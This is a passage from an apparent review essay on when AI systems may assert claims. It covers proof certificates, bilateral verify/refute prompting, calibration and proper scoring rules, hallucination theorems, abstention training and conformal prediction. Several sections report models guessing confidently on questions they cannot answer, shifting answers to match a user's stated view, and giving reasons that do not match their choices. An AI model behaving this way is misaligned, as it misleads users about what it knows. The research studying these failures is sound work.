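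Certify first has a language model break the question into requirements. It searches for each one separately and asks the model whether a retrieved passage states the required fact. Certify then applies Horn rules, which have the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", until they yield no new facts. The resulting set of facts is called the Horn closure. If the closure contains an answer, Certify removes every passage that isn't needed to support it and gives the model a certificate, which consists of the remaining passages and the derivation. If the closure contains no answer, the system abstains and names the missing fact.

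For the two films, the rule must require both dates. A graph that only connects each date to the answer does not show whether both are needed or either is enough, and Zhang proves that a method that uses only such connections must make mistakes. Horn rules also avoid the dispute over excluded middle. Their conclusions never contain "or" or "not", so constructive and classical logic agree on which facts follow from them.

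Zhang tested Certify by pairing each question with a twin whose crucial evidence had been removed from the collection. A decision counted as right if the system answered the original correctly or abstained on the twin, so a system that always abstained would score 50 percent. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, Certify scored 78.7 percent, answering 44.3 percent of the originals and 8.2 percent of the twins. Search-R1, a model trained to search before answering, scored 38.2 percent because it answered 90.4 percent of the twins, nearly as many as the 93.9 percent of originals it answered. On MuSiQue, a harder benchmark, Certify scored 60.4 percent and answered only 22.8 percent of the originals.

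The certificate also helped the model that wrote the final answer. On the questions Certify chose to answer, an eight-billion-parameter model was right 80.0 percent of the time when it read only the certificate and 56.7 percent when it read everything the search had found.

The logical rules account for little of this advantage. A language model deciding from the same linked facts scored 75.8 percent on the first benchmark and 61.0 percent on the second, close to Certify's results. Most of the benefit seems to come from searching for each requirement separately and discarding irrelevant text. The rules still have practical advantages because they need no further model calls and show what is missing. When Certify abstained on a twin and the removed fact could be traced, it correctly identified that fact 87.6 percent of the time.

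Zhang proves that Certify's decisions are sound if the search finds the right passages, the requirements are correct, and every link between a passage and a requirement is accurate. The last condition often fails. In a version that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, an audit found that only 74 to 79 percent of the accepted links were correct, even after a check that each passage was about the right person or thing. With the smaller model, this version scored 50.0 percent on MuSiQue, no better than always abstaining.

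### Certificates for the steps around a model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) more explicitly separates what is proved from what is trusted. Lean checks only the ordinary computations around a language model, and each certificate lists the model judgements it relies on without proof, which Koomullil calls oracles. Given a model's judgement of which claims the evidence supports, a certificate may establish that the supported claims make up 82.3 percent of an answer's total weight, but not that a diagnosis is right.

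One kind of certificate deals with contradicted claims. Koomullil imagines a medical system that reports 95 percent support for a recommendation, although the drug's label contradicts one of the claims behind it. The certificate records evidence for and against each claim separately, and the system blocks the answer if too much of it is contradicted. Instead of blocking the whole answer, the system can remove the contradicted claims, log them, and release the largest part that passes.

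In a test with contradictions inserted into material from the HotpotQA benchmark, this check caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of sound answers. A simpler check based on text similarity could catch them all only by wrongly blocking 26.6 percent. Koomullil had revised the test's hypotheses in earlier rounds, so the result needs repeating on new data.

A second kind of certificate applies to AI agents. Before an agent changes a file, for example, Lean checks that the action meets conditions the developers have written down. In a controlled test, this check blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, short of Koomullil's target of 95 percent, and it blocked no legitimate actions. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28 percent of the unsafe actions. The written conditions did not cover the unsafe actions that got past the Lean check, so better proof checking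 would not have stopped them.

Bug reports about incomplete code also depend on stated assumptions. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as correct if some admissible way of filling in the missing code produces the bug. That completion is the witness for the bug, and it is only as reliable as the rule for what is admissible.

### Asking for verification and refutation separately

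The systems described so far all check a model's output against something outside it. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, instead ask the model two questions about each claim, whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. They call this bilateral evaluation. The two replies give four possible results:

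- If the model can verify the claim but not refute it, the system accepts the claim.
- If it can refute the claim but not verify it, the system rejects the claim.
- If it can do neither, the system abstains for lack of knowledge.
- If it reports that it can do both, the system abstains because the model is inconsistent.

The last two results resemble Jülich's codes for missing and conflicting evidence, except that the only evidence here is the model's own opinion. The underlying logic drops the law of excluded middle because a model may be unable to verify or refute a claim. However, it does not require a witness for either verdict, so the verdicts do not meet the constructive standard for assertion.

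Allen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers, from the GPQA and SimpleQA benchmarks. They used six models from 2024 and 2025, three large and three small, and compared the two prompts with a single prompt that asked for "true" or "false". They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each label, this measure combines the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct with the share of the cases that should get the label that the model finds, then averages the results for the two labels.

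| Questions | Models | Macro-F1, single prompt | Macro-F1, two prompts | Coverage, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

On average, the second prompt raised macro-F1 by about 6 points and cut coverage from 100 percent to about 54 percent. It also used roughly twice as much text and took more than twice as long. The two scores cover different questions, because the single-prompt judge had to answer every question and the bilateral judge could skip confusing ones. The gain therefore shows that the skipped questions were harder, not that two prompts improve judgement on any particular question. Even after skipping 41 percent or more of the questions, the judges made many mistakes.

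The replies do show how unstable the models' opinions are. In about 30 percent of cases, a model reported that it could both verify and refute the same claim. In one breakdown of the SimpleQA results, GPT models did this 59 percent of the time and almost never reported that they could do neither. Claude models reported both in about 20 percent of cases and neither in 30 percent. A single true-or-false question would not have separated these replies from ordinary verdicts.

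Allen and colleagues also prove that their logic remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the basic facts, provided the system stores the model's first verdict on each claim and reuses it. The verdicts do not have to be true, so the proof would also hold for a model that guessed.

A demonstration on medication safety used 200 facts about drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive" and "anti-inflammatory painkillers are safe for the heart". The system derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts between the rules and the model's verdicts. Of these, 25 concerned opioids that the rules implied were not addictive, and 11 concerned beta-blockers that the rules implied were safe for people with asthma. The model could neither verify nor refute two of the statements. One was that aspirin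 is safe for the heart, which depends on the patient.

Unlike classical logic and the standard constructive systems, the logic that Allen and colleagues use does not let every statement follow from a contradiction. The system could therefore mark the 92 disputed conclusions and keep reasoning with the rest, which is useful for a large database that nobody can keep free of errors. But the 92 conflicts don't give a detection rate, because they leave out any false conclusions that GPT-4o accepted. If a doctor doubts the verdict on a drug, the system can support it only with the model's own explanation.

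## What does calibration allow a system to say, and how well do models meet it?

Calibration lets a system make claims that nobody can check on the spot, provided it attaches the right probability to each one. The drug checker that Allen and colleagues built could offer a doubtful doctor only GPT-4o's opinion. A calibrated system could also report how often such opinions are right. A calibration standard covers far more of what chatbots write than a standard that requires proof, but it must specify which probability is right and when a system may answer without giving one.

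Formally, a system that attaches a confidence to each claim is calibrated if, for every value *c* that it uses,

P(the claim is right, given that the stated confidence is *c*) = *c*.

The statistician A. P. Dawid discussed this condition in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. The probability on the left is defined over a population of claims, so a system may be calibrated on medical questions but not on legal ones.

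### Why honest reporting pays

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

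Suppose a system's real confidence in a claim is 0.7 and it reports *q*. With probability 0.7 its score will be (1 − *q*)², and with probability 0.3 it will be *q*². The expected score is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If a system's real confidence is 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting certainty gives 0.30. For real confidence *p* and reported confidence *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

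Some scoring rules that look just as reasonable reward exaggeration. If the score were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the expected score in the example would be 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*. Reporting the honest 70% would give 0.42, while claiming certainty would give 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better. Training a model with this rule would teach it to overstate its confidence.

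Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30 percent of days, this forecaster's average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups, one with a 50 percent chance of rain and one with a 10 percent chance, and is right about both. This forecaster is also calibrated but has a lower, and therefore better, average score of 0.17, the mean of 0.25 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. The Brier score reflects the extra information, whereas a test of calibration alone would rate the two forecasters equally. Similarly, a chatbot that gives every yes-or-no answer with 50 percent confidence is calibrated if half its answers are right, but its answers don't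 help users choose between yes and no.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Users often want a plain answer rather than a probability, so a system needs a rule for when its confidence is high enough to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the system's confidence is *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is higher than the score for abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

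To make *t* the threshold, we set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Then 1 + *L* = 1/(1 − *t*), so *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when confidence exceeds *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The penalty for an error grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so no finite penalty requires certainty before a system answers. The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. A system that is 95 percent confident will answer when the penalty is 9 points, but if only 70 percent of such answers are right, it loses an average of 2 points per answer.

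Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating this rule in the test question itself, by telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident and giving the penalty for mistakes. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Most benchmarks instead give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets the threshold at zero, so a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even for a stranger's birthday, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, so developers who select models by such scores favor models that guess.

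The proposal also offers a way to test calibration without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for each stated threshold *t*, it answers when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstains otherwise. An auditor can test this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds. But the mathematics doesn't determine *t*, so somebody still has to choose it, and in ordinary use people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be.

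### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Language models first learn to predict text, and the result of this stage is called a base model. Later stages, known as post-training, turn it into an assistant. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contain none. They make three main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source that contains only truths, with at most one relevant fact in each document.
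- The facts are arbitrary. Nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

Under these assumptions, with probability of at least 99 percent,

falsehood rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (small corrections).

The corrections shrink as the training data grow and as falsehoods outnumber facts by a wider margin. Facts seen only once matter because of a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be new by using the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far.

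Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them each give a person's birthday that is mentioned nowhere else. Turing's estimate is that about 20 percent of further statements would report a birthday the model has never seen. About 20 percent of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore also report unseen birthdays. The model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong.

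*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that respond to prompts and may reply "I don't know". It compares writing valid text with telling valid text from errors, in a test where half the examples are valid and half are random errors. A base model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate on that test, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid responses to errors. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the misclassification rate is close to one half, so the model will nearly always be wrong. This version still assumes error-free training data. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of the original theorem: calibrated models must make some errors if the probability of unseen facts exceeds the correction terms, and the rate of those errors is roughly that probability.

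The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about national capitals, which appear many times in the training data. It also does not imply that errors are inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a table and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood.

"Calibration" also has a different meaning in the theorem. There, a base model is calibrated if it produces each kind of statement about as often as people write it, whereas the standard for output concerns how often claims are right at a given confidence. When a birthday is unknown, for example, a base model can reasonably spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. The error arises when it picks one date at random and states it without qualification. A system with the same probabilities would meet the standard for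 output if it abstained or reported a confidence of 1 in 365. The theorem is therefore a reason not to present samples from a base model as settled claims, but it is not an objection to calibration as a standard.

Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI found in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that the version after reinforcement learning was much less so. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs but does not directly reward it for matching the frequencies in text.

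### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, designed for the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure both factual recall and what they call knowledge calibration. Its main index runs from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer, and a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, so the threshold for answering is 50 percent confidence. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. The best score was 13, and most of the other models would have scored higher by declining every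 question, which gives a score of 0.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the percentage of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly where it guesses instead of abstaining. The three lowest rates Artificial Analysis lists are 1 percent for MiniCPM5-1B, 12 percent for G9v3-3B and 13 percent for G9v3-39A5B. The Decoder's report on the test's launch described hallucination rates as still high.

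These rates do not measure calibration, however. A perfectly calibrated model that is 60 percent confident about each of 1,000 questions should answer all of them if the threshold is 50 percent. It would get 600 right and 400 wrong, for an index of 20, and its hallucination rate would be 100 percent because it never abstained. A model that always abstains has a rate of 0 but shows no knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, which has the lowest rate on the firm's list, is a very small model. Testing calibration would require the models' confidence in each guess. The rates are still useful to someone who wants a high threshold, because a model that guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer is a poor choice for that person unless it marks its guesses.

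Telling models the penalty only partly changes their behaviour. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a stated scoring rule. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

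| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with check | Score, error cost of 1 stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score under the stated penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

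Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties on other material. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and tested them on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong, and raising the penalty made little difference. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10 percent of the time has a negative average score once the penalty exceeds 9 points, and averages −9.1 per question when the penalty is 100. The results may differ from those on SimpleQA because models may be better at detecting that an obscure fact is unfamiliar than at detecting an error in their own reasoning.

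### Training that rewards abstention

Because instructions had so little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues changed the training reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty *L* from the derivation above. The best policy is then to abstain whenever confidence is below λ/(1 + λ).

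They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With λ = 0, the model answered almost everything and got about 15 percent wrong. With λ = 1, it learned to identify puzzles it was likely to get wrong. It abstained on about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones, and fewer than 2 percent of its responses were wrong.

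A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same trade-off on competition mathematics. The last three columns of the table give the average score per problem with a penalty of 0, 1 or 10 for each error, calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
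| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each model does best at the error penalty (λ) it trained on. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 removes almost half of the errors and gives up only one right answer in a hundred. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 10 removes more than half of the remaining errors but gives up about a quarter of all the problems. The right trade-off depends on how much errors harm the user.

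The training does not always find the best policy. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle and so scored 0. The model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 when the penalty for an error was 20, which shows that many puzzles were safe to answer even at that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model that would adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its behaviour shifted only weakly in the right direction, and it did not match the separately trained models. This method therefore does not yet achieve behavioural calibration across all thresholds, which the proposal for stated confidence targets calls for.

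Whether a model abstained in these experiments may also have depended on chance, since "I don't know" often meant only that one attempt at reasoning had failed. When the puzzle model with λ = 1 abstained, the researchers asked it the same question again, and its accuracy rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A system can fail by giving a wrong answer to a good question or by answering a question that has no right answer, such as one that rests on a false assumption. In principle, it could avoid both errors by using a single calibrated confidence score to decide when to answer. No answer to an unanswerable question is right, so a calibrated system would have almost no confidence in any answer it gave to one. Wagner (2026) tested whether real models' confidence works this way in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*.

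Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, most of them on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark. Wagner measured confidence from the probabilities a model gave to the words of its own answer. Each score is the chance that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right from wrong answers, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, where larger models did no better. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the second task.

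The internal result is less impressive than it looks, because the two kinds of question in SelfAware use different vocabulary. A classifier that only counted the words in each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on false assumptions. On CREPE, word counts reached only 0.59. The models' confidence was close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58, and the internal signal fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. When asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, four models scored 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as any others.

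Invented names are easier to catch than false assumptions about familiar things. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports that 57 models, asked about 200 bacterial species that do not exist and allowed to answer "NA", wrongly classified them in 33.6 percent of all responses. The rate for individual models ran from 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano to 92 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Wagner likewise found that one model's ordinary confidence did well on questions about invented countries, with a score of 0.90, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. False assumptions about familiar things do not lower confidence in this way. When a question contains one, telling the user that the assumption is wrong is also more useful than reporting lower confidence.

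### Probabilities for p and not p

A system's probabilities should also fit together. In classical probability theory, the probabilities of p and "not p" add up to 1, and "p or not p" has probability 1. (Non-classical theories relax this.) The Brier score shows what a system loses by breaking the rule. Suppose it gives p a confidence of 0.7 and "not p" a confidence of 0.6. If it lowers both by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, its total score improves whichever is true:

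| Stated confidence | Total score if p is true | Total score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has this weakness. Coherence does not guarantee calibration, though. A system that always gives its first guess 0.9 and the opposite 0.1 is coherent even if its first guess is right only half the time. If a calibration test includes each question in only one form, it will not detect whether the system gives incompatible probabilities to a claim and its opposite.

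Models have often failed tests of coherence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) cite their 2025 finding that the confidence models report does not satisfy the basic axioms of probability. Allen and colleagues found a cruder version of this failure using bilateral prompts, with models often reporting that they could both verify and refute a claim.

Wording that adds no new evidence can also have a large effect. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) presented 2,000 true statements twice each, once with the remark "I know that this statement is factually correct" and once with "incorrect" instead of "correct". Compared with a neutral wording, the first remark raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by more than 35 percent, and the second lowered it by nearly 30 percent. The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy differed by about 68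 percentage points between the best and worst wordings, compared with 15 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are old models, and the test's design somewhat exaggerates the problem. A user's claim is some evidence, and a system that weighs such claims correctly for ordinary users will look badly calibrated in a test where every user who says "incorrect" is mistaken. But such a system should still lower its confidence when it changes its answer to agree with the user, and o3-mini evidently did not lower it enough.

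More capable models seem to be more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social-science experiment turned out. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to held-back prompts. For the most capable models, this number ranked between 80 and 95 percent of the responses correctly, and the stated probabilities were fairly good measures of it. Weaker models were much less predictable. They might call an event 60 percent likely under one prompt and refuse a favourable bet on it under another.

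This is evidence that capable models have a stable degree of confidence that governs what they do, and a calibration standard can apply to that confidence. It does not show that the confidence is accurate, because a model can be consistently wrong. It also does not extend to the reasons models give, which may be less useful than their confidence figures. In simple choices between two options, Freedman and Toni could predict a model's choice from its earlier choices 80 percent of the time, but the factor the model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only 61 percent of the time.

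### Conformal methods

If a model's own confidence is unreliable, developers can correct for it from outside. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns the scores of any model into sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate. To get a rate of 90 percent, a developer might proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
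2. For each question, note how much probability the model gave to the right answer, and subtract it from 1. The result is an error score, which is high when the model did badly.
3. Put the 99 error scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, output every answer whose error score would be at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.75. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to four possible answers, the system outputs the first two, because only their probabilities are at least 0.25.

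The guarantee needs one assumption, called exchangeability. The new question must be no different in kind from the 99, so that any order of the 100 questions was equally likely. The error score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ties can only help). It has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the output contains the right answer. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model gets a higher cut-off and longer lists of answers.

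The 90 percent guarantee applies to the procedure's results overall, not to each answer. Suppose that 80 percent of users' questions are easy and the output always contains the right answer, while the other 20 percent are hard and the output contains it half the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as promised. But a user with a hard question has a 50 percent chance of getting an output that lacks the right answer, and cannot tell from the output which kind of question it was. Developers can set separate cut-offs for groups they can identify in advance, such as easy and hard questions, but not for each individual case. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for continuous data and without further assumptions, any method with a guarantee for every individual case must give uselessly large sets.

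The guarantee can also fail when only some of the outputs are used. Suppose a system answers only when its list has a single entry. Out of 1,000 questions, 500 might produce single answers, of which 90 are wrong, and 500 might produce longer lists, of which 10 miss the right answer. The lists contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 questions, as guaranteed, but only 82 percent of the single answers are right.

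A developer who wants to limit errors among selected cases has to measure them directly. Wagner sets separate limits for two kinds of failure, answering unanswerable questions and giving wrong answers. After choosing the thresholds on one set of questions, Wagner counts the failures on a fresh set and computes an upper bound on the true rate. For the eight-billion-parameter model on SelfAware, a policy with one threshold for answerability and another for confidence met both limits while keeping 75 percent of the correct answers, compared with 31 percent for a single confidence threshold. The limits were loose. They allowed the system to answer up to 15 percent of unanswerable questions, and they allowed a wrong-answer rate of up to 50 percent because the models were right on only 28 to 42 percent of the answerable questions.

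All these guarantees fail if the questions change. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend an answer against challenges from another, and treated the answer as reliable if the challenger accepted it and the defender had never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, answers to 77 percent of the questions in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond passed this test. Of those answers, 84.2 percent were right, about 30 points more than among the rest. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the answers accepted by weaker pairs of models were sometimes no more likely to be right than the rejected ones, and sometimes less likely. A system that still reported the accuracy rate from GPQA Diamond on those questions would have badly misled its users.

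## Where do proof and calibration give different verdicts?

Proof and calibration disagree about claims that are very probable but unproved, about long answers, and about the future. They agree about many other claims. Under either standard, a system that has the factorisation 91 = 7 × 13 may assert that 91 is composite, and a system with no evidence about a stranger's birthday should not name a date. In the cases below, a system under the proof rule presents a claim as settled only if it has a certificate. A calibrated system states its probability, but asserts the claim without a number when its confidence passes a threshold that depends on how serious an error would be.

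### A lottery ticket

*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2021) describes a fair lottery in which Miriam holds one of 2,000 tickets. Suppose the organisers have drawn the winning number but not announced it. The probability that Miriam's ticket lost is 99.95 percent, so a calibrated system with a threshold of 99 percent may tell her "Your ticket lost." The proof rule forbids this, because the odds are the only evidence and they would be the same if she held the winning ticket.

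Many philosophers reach the same verdict as the proof rule. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson used a lottery to argue for the knowledge norm, which says that one should assert p only if one knows p. If someone tells Miriam flatly that her ticket did not win, she will assume they have seen the result, and she may fairly resent the claim when she learns that they relied on the odds. Her complaint would be just as fair in a larger lottery, where the probability that her ticket lost is closer to 1, so high probability alone does not seem to entitle anyone to make the assertion.

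The knowledge norm is weaker than the proof rule. Someone who read the winning number in a newspaper can know that their ticket lost without having anything to show a doubter. But both rule out assertions based only on the odds.

Part of Miriam's complaint may be about stakes. At 99.95 percent confidence, a flat answer is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is less than 1,999 times the benefit of a right answer. If Miriam will throw the ticket away when told that it lost, she loses the jackpot if the answer is wrong, and a calibrated system with a suitable threshold would tell her only that the ticket almost certainly lost. But stakes do not explain why the flat sentence still sounds wrong to many people when nothing depends on it.

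The threshold rule also leads to the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. If the system may say that Miriam's ticket lost, it may say the same of each of the other 1,999. Together these statements imply that no ticket won, but the system may also say that one did. A higher threshold does not help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. The system can avoid it by stating probabilities instead, which are 99.95 percent that any given ticket lost and zero that all of them did.

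The paradox does not arise under the proof rule. Proofs that each of the 2,000 tickets lost would combine into a proof that none won, which would contradict the rules of the lottery. The system may still assert that some ticket won. It cannot name the ticket, just as Hardy could not say which words he had heard, but here the organisers have a sure method of finding the winner.

### The case for weak assertion

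Mandelkern and Dorst reject the knowledge norm. In their version of the story, the draw has not happened yet, and Miriam says she bought a ticket instead of saving for retirement. A friend replies, "You're not going to win the lottery!" The friend does not know this by the usual standards of epistemology, but the reply seems perfectly reasonable.

Some of their examples have much lower probabilities. John is bringing takeaway for dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance that it will be Indian. When somebody asks what John will bring, Liam can say "He'll bring Indian." In another version of the lottery, a colleague, Claire, has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500 other people have one each. "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer to "Who will win?", although its probability is only 25 percent. By the threshold rule, that answer is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error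 is less than a third of the reward for a right answer.

On their view, speakers should say what they believe, and belief itself does not require much evidence. Assertion and belief both involve a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Liam could have said "He'll bring some kind of food", which is much more likely to be true but useless to someone choosing a wine. A speaker in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example makes the opposite choice to Liam's, answering "Somewhere in Canada" when asked where a friend spends the summer. The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada.

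Another of Williamson's arguments is that hearers can usually respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker knows. Mandelkern and Dorst answer with a conversation in which Liam says he doesn't know what food John will bring. Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam says that John will get Indian food. It would be absurd for Mark to then ask Liam how he knows.

A defender of the knowledge norm can say that Liam is predicting or guessing, not asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to finer distinctions among speech acts, but they point out that defining assertion by its strict standard makes the knowledge norm true by definition. They study every use of a declarative sentence to communicate something.

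Developers can still adopt a strict definition of assertion for AI output, even if people assert things more loosely in conversation. The examples of weak assertion bear instead on whether a plain sentence presents its content as settled. Liam's sentence does not, because everyone involved knows that nobody can be sure what John will order. A person who asks a chatbot for a filing deadline usually doesn't share such an understanding with it, and the chatbot may state a guess in the same tone as a fact it has looked up. Mandelkern and Dorst hold that the standard for assertion varies with context, and they allow that mathematics and logic may be exceptions to some of their claims. On their view, a chatbot has some licence to guess when the user has asked for a guess, but little by default.

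### A hundred claims in one answer

Suppose a perfectly calibrated chatbot writes a report of 100 claims and is 99 percent confident of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the report probably contains at least one mistake. For the whole report to have a 99 percent chance of being correct, each claim would need about a 99.99 percent chance of being true.

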